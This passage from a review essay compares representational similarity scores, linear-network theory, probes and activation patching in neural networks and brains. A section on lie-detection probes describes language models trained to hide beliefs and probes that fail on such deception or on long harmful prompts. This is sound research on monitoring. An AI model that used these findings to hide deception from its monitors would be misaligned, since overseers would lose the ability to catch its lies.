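The best theoretical argument for these scores is that they summarise what a linear readout could extract. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) assign a random target value to each input and fit the best linear readout of those targets from each of two systems, with a penalty on large weights. They measure agreement between the readouts by multiplying their two outputs for each input and summing the products. This agreement, averaged over random targets and normalised, is exactly linear CKA. Penalising the readout's activity instead of its weights gives a version of CCA that averages the squared correlations. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average, but the reverse holds only when the activity has a low effective dimensionality.

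So a high CKA is evidence about usable information, but it describes an average over random targets, and researchers usually care about a few particular variables. In the two-signal example, the penalty on weights makes the readout of the motion signal nine times as strong as that of the cue, so the average hardly reflects the cue. But Harvey and colleagues' formula also works for a single chosen target. For the cue, it correctly gives an agreement of zero.

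Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make a related argument based on usable information, which is the reduction in uncertainty that a predictor of limited power can achieve. Information that only a very complex decoder could extract does not count as usable for a simple one. They measured how well each of two layers could reconstruct the other using only rotation and rescaling, and took the lower of the two results. In simple layered image classifiers, this measure explained 94 percent of the variation in CKA and 91 percent in RSA, but only 65 percent in SVCCA. The standard scores are therefore reasonable stand-ins for a quantity with a clear meaning, at least in these networks. The study did not test transformers or compare architectures.

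They also found that as reconstruction became nearly perfect, it became almost certain that one layer could replace the other with little loss of accuracy. A merely high score doesn't guarantee this. The two systems in the example score 0.90 by their measure, but Y would still be useless to any later stage that needed the cue.

Geometric scores detect some known differences between networks well. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested whether scores could separate 35 vision models into families with the same architecture and type of training. RSA and linear CKA did this very well, with average similarity almost four standard deviations higher within families than between them. Linear predictivity did worse, because its flexible fit can make very different models look alike. But a score that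 separates families well may be a poor guide to whether two recurrent networks solve a task in the same way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found that geometric scores cluster networks by architecture and activation function even when their fixed points are much the same.

DSA is meant for that purpose. Behrad and colleagues showed that scores from a faster version of it barely changed when they deformed a ring of fixed points, but did change when they turned the ring into a line. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared DSA with CKA and the Procrustes distance on trained networks. The target task combined several simpler ones, such as waiting before a response or choosing the weaker of two stimuli. Earlier research had found that networks build the dynamics for such a task from the dynamics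 for its parts. The team therefore expected similarity to networks trained on the full task to be highest for networks trained on all the parts, lower for those trained on some of the parts, and lowest for untrained ones.

With 72 networks per training schedule, only DSA produced this order. It was also the only score for which networks with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy. That relationship was weak, explaining 12 percent of the variation, and accuracy is a crude measure of how a network computes. DSA also missed finer differences in how many subtasks two networks shared. The researchers did not establish why the other scores failed and used no brain data.

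DSA has its own settings that researchers must choose. Guilhot and colleagues joined 33 delayed copies of the activity, and Behrad and colleagues warn that keeping too many directions adds spurious dynamics while keeping too few loses real ones. The size of a DSA score is also hard to interpret. In a test on simulated data, DSA was the measure least affected by noise, but its scores were also the furthest from zero when the underlying dynamics were the same.

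### Controls for a reported score

A raw score needs a chance level. Gröger and colleagues estimate it by shuffling the rows of one table, typically 200 times, and recomputing the score after each shuffle. If τ is the value that only 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. A raw score of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.85 becomes 0.33. If the study reports the best match among many layers, the researcher has to repeat the whole search for every shuffle, using the same shuffle for all layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adopts this procedure too. The method assumes that the rows are interchangeable, which successive moments of one trial are not. For a recurrent network, it therefore makes more sense to shuffle whole trials than single time steps.

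Beating chance shows little, since the two systems in the example would do so easily given enough inputs. Cloos and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the average over conditions, to test whether the network matches anything beyond the general time course of a trial. Comparing one half of the recorded neurons with the other, or one animal with another, gives an idea of how high a score could reasonably be. If the claim concerns a particular variable, the researcher also has to check for that variable directly in both systems.

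Studies that rank several models should test whether their method can identify the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision models and a large set of human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted each model to the human data with a linear transformation, used it to generate artificial judgements as noisy as the real ones, and then fitted all 20 models to those judgements from scratch. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 80 percent of the time. The method did better than chance, which would be 5 percent, but more data did not remove the errors, because the fitted transformations made different models too similar. This test used behaviour instead of neural recordings, but a study of recurrent networks could do the same by treating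 each trained network in turn as the brain.

A low score needs checking as well, because two networks can differ for reasons unrelated to the task or architecture. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same problem. Noisier data made the networks less alike, as measured by a score based on nearest neighbours. The networks were least alike when the number of training examples was roughly the most they could fit exactly, and became more alike with either fewer or more. Comparisons between architectures should therefore use the same training data and several random starting points for each architecture, to show how much the score varies when only the starting point changes.

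## Whether similar representations mean similar computation

Suppose a similarity score has passed all these controls, so two systems do arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers usually want to conclude that the systems also compute similar things. At a minimum, this means that they compute the same function, giving the same output for every input. It may also mean that they reach that output through similar steps.

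Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a kind of network simple enough for them to describe every perfect solution to a task. They showed that two networks can have the same function without having the same representations, and vice versa.

### Changing the geometry without changing the output

The network has two layers and no nonlinear units. It turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and then into an output y = W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q:

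(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

But the hidden activity changes from h to Qh, which usually alters the distances and angles between inputs.

For example, suppose a network has to copy two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to its output. In the simplest solution, W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, so the hidden activity is also (1, 0) and (0, 1). These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Now let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1). The hidden activity becomes (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the cosine similarity rises to 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. The new readout, with rows (1, −10) and (0, 10), magnifies the small remaining difference, so the output is still (1, 0) and (0, 1).

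Judging by their hidden layers, the first network treats the two inputs as unrelated and the second treats them as nearly identical. Yet the two networks give the same output for every possible input.

Canonical correlation analysis and unpenalised linear regression are unaffected by any invertible Q, so they would correctly match these two networks. But they can fail when a network carries input information that the task doesn't require into its hidden layer and cancels it in the readout. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the set of perfect solutions, then used regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The result depended mainly on whether the networks carried this irrelevant information, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

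It is even easier to keep the representation and change the function. If we swap the two rows of W₂ in the original network, each input produces the other's output. The swap doesn't change the hidden layer, so every score that compares hidden layers gives a perfect match.

### Solutions with a unique similarity matrix

Some perfect solutions have much less freedom than others. Braun and colleagues divided them into four types and worked out which similarity matrices each type allows. Here, the similarity matrix HᵀH contains the similarities between inputs, where H = W₁X and each column of X is an input.

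| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the task error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique, and reflects the targets |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique, and reflects both inputs and targets |

For the last two types, the hidden activity can still rotate or reflect, but this leaves all distances and angles the same. The researchers illustrated the difference with a task of learning where items belonged in a hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that were closer in the hierarchy had more similar hidden activity. In one of the general solutions, the items' hidden activity formed the outline of an elephant.

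A unique similarity matrix still does not identify the function. If a minimum representation-norm network fits its targets exactly, its similarity matrix is (YᵀY)^(1/2), where the columns of Y are the target outputs. Rotating all the targets changes the function but leaves YᵀY unchanged. In the copying example, a network that copies its inputs and one that swaps them therefore have the same similarity matrix. The two unique matrices also usually differ, so two networks that perform the same task can match imperfectly even if both have small weights.

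Networks might end up with these more constrained solutions because the solutions have some practical advantage, but neither generalisation nor robustness to input noise favours them. In the copying example, the networks before and after the change by Q give the same outputs for every input, so they have the same error on any test. The extra error from input noise depends only on ‖W₂W₁‖², which is also the same for both networks.

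Noise in the weights is different. If small random errors disturb both layers, with suitably scaled variances, the expected extra error is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

apart from a constant. For the original network this is 2 + 2 = 4. After the change by Q it is 2.01 + 201, or about 203, because the readout now has to use large weights to separate two nearly identical patterns. The same small disturbance therefore does about 50 times as much damage. The lowest possible value in this example is 4, and every network that reaches it keeps the two inputs at right angles.

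Two networks may represent the inputs in the same way because both had to tolerate unreliable weights. Braun and colleagues suggest that the same requirement might also contribute to similarities between artificial networks and brains, whose synapses fluctuate.

### Experiments with nonlinear networks

Nobody can yet describe every perfect solution for nonlinear networks in general, so Braun and colleagues studied these networks by experiment. They trained a network of 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights, and images of the same digit came to have similar hidden activity. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 of the images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

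That experiment preserved the labels but let the exact outputs shift. The researchers also made three changes that preserve the outputs exactly:

- adding units with outgoing weights of zero;
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

Such changes could make the similarity matrix lose its resemblance to the task. Without noise, the altered networks were as accurate on new images as the originals, but their accuracy fell faster when noise was added to the weights. For instance, an added unit does nothing until noise gives it an outgoing weight and it starts to feed irrelevant activity into the output. Duplication did the least harm, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. None of the three changes made the networks more sensitive to noise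 in the images. These results agree with the linear theory, although they cover only a small network and a few ways of altering it.

### Easy and hard features

Braun and colleagues had to construct their elephants deliberately, but Lampinen and colleagues describe a mismatch between representation and computation that arises in ordinary training. In their example, a small layered network learned to report two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was a linear function of the inputs, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network reported both without error on new inputs.

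In the last layer before the output, the network used the two features in the same way, since a linear readout classified each one. However, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in that layer and the hard feature for about 5 percent. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

This imbalance skewed the results when the researchers compared networks using RSA, with five networks for each combination of features. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same set of hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. A researcher who used these scores to infer which networks performed the same task would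 have been wrong.

Networks can represent a nonlinear feature in incompatible ways. For example, the exclusive-or function (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network could compute it by subtracting the output of a unit for "both inputs are 1" from that of a unit for "at least one input is 1". Another could add the outputs of a unit for "only the first input is 1" and a unit for "only the second input is 1".

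| Inputs | Hidden activity, first network | Hidden activity, second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first network no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), while the second no longer distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), so no transformation can recover either hidden layer from the other. RSA with squared distances gives these networks a score of −1, the lowest possible, and linear CKA gives 0.2. The low scores correctly show that the networks take different steps, but they are not evidence of different functions, since both networks compute the same one.

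Learning order also contributes to the imbalance, because networks tend to learn easy features first and to represent more strongly whatever they learn first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Similar biases appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, and generally persisted with different training algorithms and with dropout or penalties on large weights.

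These results also cast doubt on estimating the noise ceiling, the highest score researchers expect a model to reach, by comparing one brain with another. If two brains solve a hard problem in incompatible ways, the activity involved in solving it will look like noise. A model could then reach the ceiling by matching only the features that brains represent in the same way.

Cryptography separates representation from computation much more sharply. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version hides each two-digit number by adding a secret key and dropping any hundreds. With keys of 57 and 88, the number 12 becomes 69 and the number 30 becomes 18. A computer given only 69 and 18 can add them to get 87. Anyone who knows the keys can subtract both from 87, add back 100, and recover the true sum, 42. Real schemes extend this to any calculation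 built from additions and multiplications.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an example to show that a system can compute with a variable even when no simple decoder could find it. They do not suggest that brains or trained networks encrypt their activity. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they think similar limits may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

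Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The easy feature does influence the network's behaviour, and the network trained on both features resembles the easy-only network because they share a computation. But the analysis gives only a partial understanding, which researchers could mistake for a complete one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting with a full description of what the system can do, because any behaviour that the known representations cannot explain shows that the analysis has missed something.

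### Language models and brain recordings

This advice is much harder to follow when one of the systems is a human brain. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. They used linear regression to predict held-out recordings from each model's activity, then divided the correlation between prediction and recording by an estimated noise ceiling.

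The best model overall, GPT2-XL, reached nearly 100 percent of the ceiling on two of the datasets and 32 percent on the third. The team described this as predicting nearly all the explainable variance in responses to sentences. The ceilings were low, with correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, and even the highest corresponds to only about a tenth of the total variance in the recordings.

Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, with an average correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks was not related to how well models predicted the recordings. The team concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Untrained models with random weights also scored well above chance, so the team argued that the architecture contributed to the match.

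Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three datasets and found that the results depended heavily on how the original team had split the data. That team had assigned samples to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain activity is similar at neighbouring moments, partly for reasons unrelated to language, so a model can score well just by giving neighbouring moments similar representations. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that did only this and contained no linguistic information. With random splits, it predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

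The critics then kept whole passages, sentences or stories together when they split the data. GPT2-XL scored lower, and much simpler features could account for most of what it still predicted. In one dataset, position in the text, word rate and static word vectors (which don't change with context) accounted for over 85 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In the other two datasets, position and word rate alone accounted for over 80 percent and nearly 100 percent. Among models that use context, how well a model predicted the next word no longer correlated significantly with how well it predicted brain responses.

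Position and word rate also accounted for more than 98 percent of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) had already worked out in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* how a network with random weights could encode sentence length. A nonlinear function in its first layer gives every token's vector a positive average, so when researchers add up the vectors for a sentence, that average grows with the number of tokens.

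The critique does not apply to the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found only one with random splits. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, accepted the correction but warned against generalising from three small and somewhat unusual datasets. The relationship with next-word prediction has also been found in larger datasets, including one with brain scans from 100 people. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that correlations between models and brain scans remained after reducing the number of dimensions, and were specific to models trained on human language. So there is good evidence that language models contain information that predicts brain activity, but less evidence that they process it as the brain does.

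*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar representations mean similar computation, using brain scans from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. In all three languages, transformer activity predicted responses across a wide network of brain regions. If the model and the brain processed language through similar stages, deeper layers should have matched different regions from shallow ones, but the pattern hardly changed from layer to layer. Context-sensitive representations did not consistently predict brain responses better than static word vectors, although they explained some additional variance. The differences between layers also did not correspond to how well each layer predicted words or how strongly it compressed information.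 The researchers think the match mostly reflects information about words that the model keeps from layer to layer.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* provides some evidence on the other side. This 2026 study trained a language model to become worse at predicting brain recordings while continuing to train it on language modelling. This model did worse on linguistic tasks than a control model trained in a similar way to preserve its match with the brain. The result suggests that the information behind the match is useful for language, but it does not show that the model and the brain use that information in the same way.

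### Word length and the auditory cortex

Language models can predict activity in the early auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech, even when they have been trained only on written text. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, looked for an explanation using brain scans of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories.

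They suspected simple properties of the text, such as the number of letters. To remove a property from a model's activity, they used linear regression to predict the activity from that property, then subtracted the prediction. With these properties removed, the text models lost almost all their ability to predict activity in the early auditory cortex. Longer written words usually contain more speech sounds, so the models could previously predict responses to sound from information about spelling.

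After the researchers removed simple properties of the text or sound, the text models kept most of their predictive power in regions that process language at a later stage, while models trained on speech fell to chance there. Both kinds of model had predicted these regions well before the removal, but for different reasons.

Toneva, one of the researchers, describes a follow-up in which her team found and disrupted a text model's information about word length. The model could then no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. She says the team recognised the problem only because neuroscientists already understand this region fairly well. In a less familiar region, researchers could easily have accepted the match as evidence of a shared computation.

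### Solutions that training favours

The theorem about linear networks covers every perfect solution, including many that training would never reach. If training reliably finds solutions with small weights, the similarity matrix is much less arbitrary, and a match or mismatch between two networks is more informative. Braun and colleagues note that their results are compatible with evidence that gradient descent tends to find such solutions. When they trained the digit network from small weights, its similarity matrix reflected the digits, and they got a different matrix only by deliberately altering the network.

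Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, strengthens this preference. According to *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025), training with weight decay tends to give every layer weights of the same overall size and to restrict the weights to a few independent directions. In the copying example, the change by Q leaves one layer with a squared size of 2.01 and the other with 201, and weight decay would keep pushing the network away from this imbalance. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) found that the hidden activity of trained nonlinear networks aligns with their targets, but that the weights align with this activity only when weight decay is strong enough.

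Random variation during training can have a similar effect. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a small sample of the data, which makes the updates noisy. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) proves that this noise makes every hidden layer of one deep linear network arrange the inputs like every hidden layer of another trained separately, whatever their starting weights. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) points out that most networks that solve the task perfectly do not match in this way, so the match comes from the training.

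The same paper shows that weight decay breaks the perfect agreement when two networks receive the same data in different forms. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that the minimum weight-norm solution depends on the inputs as well as the targets. Suppose a second copying network receives (0, 4) instead of (0, 1) but must still output (0, 1). With the smallest possible weights, its hidden activity vector is twice as long for that input as for the other, while in the original network the two vectors are equally long. A small recurrent network and a language model receive their inputs in very different forms, so small weights alone would not give them the same geometry.

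When two networks are trained in similar ways on similar inputs, the tendency toward small weights makes a high similarity score better evidence that their targets have a similar structure. How far this extends to brains is less clear. Unreliable synapses might create a similar tendency, but small weights alone did not give the best match to the recordings from mouse motor cortex.

Small weights also do not remove the bias towards easy features. Lampinen and colleagues give two possible explanations for the similarities that researchers often find between different systems. Common constraints may lead the systems to similar solutions, or the systems may merely share the easy features that dominate their representations. If the second explanation is right, a small network and a frontier model could score as highly similar even though the small network lacks the hard features behind the larger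 model's more advanced abilities.

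## What linear probes and interventions show

A similarity score summarises whole patterns of activity, so it can miss a variable that accounts for little of the variance. Researchers usually look for a particular variable by training a linear probe to read it from the network's activity. They can then change the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

### How a probe works

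The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which they already know the variable's value, y, and saves the activity h at one layer and position. Linear regression then finds the weights w and constant b that bring

ŷ = w · h + b

as close as possible to the true values. If the variable has only two values, such as true and false, the probe chooses between them according to whether ŷ is positive. The network's own weights stay the same throughout. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that played no part in the fit.

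Neuroscientists call the same procedure decoding. In their version, h lists the firing rates of the recorded neurons, and y might be the direction the dots moved. A decoder for a brain relies on a small sample of neurons whose responses vary from trial to trial, so it can fail even if the brain area carries the variable. A probe on an artificial network can read every unit, which makes a failure more informative.

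Researchers use probes to support three different claims:

- the activity contains information about the variable;
- the information is in linear form, so a weighted sum can extract it;
- the network uses the information.

Finding information in a network's activity means little, because the input contains that information too. For example, a text that mentions five cats contains the number of cats before any network reads it, and no layer can hold more information about the text than the text itself does.

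Showing that a variable can be decoded linearly is more informative than showing that the activity determines it, because the first doesn't follow from the second. Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, and the variable is whether they match. The activity determines the answer, but no linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right. Later parts of a network also begin by taking weighted sums, so they can easily use information in linear form.

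A network may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activity. In the dots task, researchers could still decode the colour of the dots from monkey A's prefrontal activity when the animal was ignoring colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks' activity, and warns that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

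### Why high accuracy is not enough

Layers in large models have so many units that a probe can fit almost any labels. Suppose a researcher has 500 examples from a layer of 4,096 units, and puts them in a table H with one row per example. If the examples are in general position, no row is a weighted sum of the others, and the equation

H w = y

has a solution for every possible list y of 500 labels, including labels chosen by flipping a coin. The probe can therefore classify its training examples perfectly whatever the network represents. Even with 8,194 examples, which is twice the number of values the probe can adjust, half of all possible labellings would still be linearly separable.

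Held-out examples expose this kind of fit, because a probe trained on coin flips predicts only about half of new coin flips correctly. However, held-out examples can share too much with the training examples. If the same words appear in both sets, for instance, a probe for parts of speech may just memorise which ones are nouns. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this memorisation. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label in both sets, so a probe can do well only by memorising. If the probe does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

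Control tasks do not show whether a probe has learned the intended variable or something correlated with it. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, many directions fit the training set, and training can settle on any feature that fits well enough. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small language model's honest and false answers about 12 facts from one subject, then tested it on two other subjects. The probe scored perfectly on both, whether it was trained on geography, science or history. But the lies all followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

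### Lie detectors on new data

Lie detection has become a major test of probes in language models. Researchers usually say a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. They take its belief to be what it outputs consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe detected at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the experiment and found an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2 percent.

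Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested probes on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the models to lie about trivia, the probes tended to work better on more capable models. The team then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They kept only responses whose written reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief, as evidence that the model held it. On these models, the 2025 type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

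A new probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When a prompt rather than training made a model hide its belief about gender, the older probe was already near chance, while the new one scored 0.85. The older probe therefore did not detect this kind of lie, while training probably caused the new probe's decline.

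In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated what earlier probes had learned. They had three models answer factual questions, both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. At first, every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt.

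Another test compared true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe rated a correct 13 in round brackets against an incorrect 11 in square ones. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one.

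| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

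A score far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the answers in the wrong order. The three older probes in the table had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. The new probe could not use obedience the same way, because some prompts in its training data required false answers. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, and its performance on role-play is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly when truth was set against obedience, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

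Al Zami and colleagues studied lies worded identically to honest answers. The lies came from a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions they have shown they can answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, checking whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using the model's internal activity. The researchers therefore compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." They also built a new probe direction by writing the same denial into the model's replies to questions it could answer and questions nobody could. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth.

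Al Zami and colleagues compared six lie detectors, allowing each false alarms on 1 percent of honest answers. The best result on any model was 47 percent of lies caught. If 1 in every 1,000 answers were a lie, a detector with that result would flag about 1,046 of 100,000 answers, and only 47 of those would be lies.

Detectors more flexible than linear probes can also fail to generalize. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to classify their own answers as lies or truths. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for new types. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes can do better when researchers know what type of deception to expect and choose a probe to match.

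Probes for other purposes can also fail on new data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7 percent of short harmful prompts and 99.1 percent of long ones. In a long prompt, a few harmful sentences hardly change the average. Another probe, which averaged over short windows and took the highest average, missed 3 percent of the long prompts, although the team had trained it on short ones.

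### A count that does not reach the answer

A probe may read the right variable even if the network does not use that variable properly. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) examined why language models often miscount. The study used models from three families, with 0.4 billion to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. Each of the 4,320 main prompts contained a short passage and a question about how many cats it mentioned. Garcia varied the numbers of cats and other animals, the passage length and the spacing between mentions.

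Linear probes recovered the count almost perfectly. In Qwen3-8B, the best probe explained 99.7 percent of the variance. When Garcia shuffled the counts among the prompts 200 times, no probe explained more than 4.5 percent, so having many dimensions to fit could not account for the result. Rounding a probe's output to the nearest digit gave the right answer 98.7 percent of the time, but when the model itself had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it was right only 13.7 percent of the time, barely above the chance rate of 11 percent.

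The output layer scores each token k by taking the dot product of the final activity h and that token's row of weights, e_k. If the count lies along a direction c at right angles to e_k, then e_k · c = 0, and changing the count does not change that token's score. Garcia compared the probes' directions with the rows for number tokens. The average absolute cosine was 0.016, about the same as the 0.013 expected for random directions. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115, so information that does reach the output can be much better aligned. Two other ways of finding the count direction gave cosines of about 0.04, three times the random value, but these directions were still nearly at right angles to the rows.

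Garcia then tried several ways of getting the count into the answer:

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Correct when choosing among nine digits | Correct when writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Use the probe's rounded count | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Retrain the nine digit rows | 60.7% | 0% |
| Retrain a small addition to the attention weights | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Retraining the output layer's digit rows helped when the model had to pick a digit, but in free writing other tokens still outscored the digits. Changing the attention weights worked better, even though it left the output rows unchanged, so the misaligned rows are only part of the explanation. The model also fails to convert the count into a form its output layer can use.

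The unmodified model's accuracy in free writing ranged from 0.1 to 38.8 percent, depending on the prompt format and answer length tested. Both kinds of retraining also used counting examples, so they show that the count was available, but not whether or how the original model used it. To find that out, researchers have to change the model's activity without changing its weights.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

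The most common intervention of this kind is activation patching, which swaps activity between two runs of the same network:

1. Run the network on a source input and save its activity.
2. Run it on a target input that requires a different answer.
3. At one layer and position, replace the target's activity with the source's.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer moves towards the source's, the replaced activity affects the answer.

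Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count up to ten shapes. The model has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token, from which it produces its final answer. They swapped activity between images with different numbers of shapes and compared the results with those of probes trained to read the total count.

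| Activity | Can a probe read the count? | Does a swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Shapes, final layers | Yes | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The final-layer result for shapes follows partly from the design, because changing the shapes can't affect the answer once the summary token has stopped receiving information from them. Huang and Chang suggest that the summary token has little effect in the middle layers because attention is still adding new information to it.

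The middle-layer result for shapes is more surprising. The researchers moved the activity for a shape that appeared in both images from the image with two shapes to the image with one. The model then answered two, although the swap had not added a shape. The activity must have carried some information about the rest of the source image, but not a precise count, because in a test with three shapes a similar swap raised the answer from one to two and never to three.

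In other models, probe and intervention results differ in other ways. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used 500 questions to train probes that distinguish spatial from symbolic reasoning. In one model, probes worked about equally well across the layers, but interventions worked only in some of them. In another, probes worked only in certain layers, and changing activity along a single direction had no effect.

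Probes and interventions sometimes agree. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concluded that the number features its probes had found drive a model's counting. Before any intervention, the model counted up to 49 stones perfectly. In one experiment, the researchers blocked attention to between one and five stones, which should lower the answer by the same number. Blocking attention also hides the stones, so this experiment is a more direct test of where the model gets its count than of the features the probes found.

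### Swapping a single variable

Replacing all the activity at a position changes every variable stored there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for a subspace that holds just one variable. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) applied DAS to small recurrent networks and transformers. Each network received up to 20 tokens followed by a trigger, then had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop.

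DAS begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm. Here, the network might keep a count that goes up by one for each token before the trigger and down by one for each response. It would also need a second variable, the phase, to record whether the trigger had appeared. The search then has four steps:

1. Multiply the hidden state h by a rotation Q to get new coordinates, z = Qh. Assign some of these coordinates to the count.
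2. Replace the target's count coordinates with the source's and rotate back:

   h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source]

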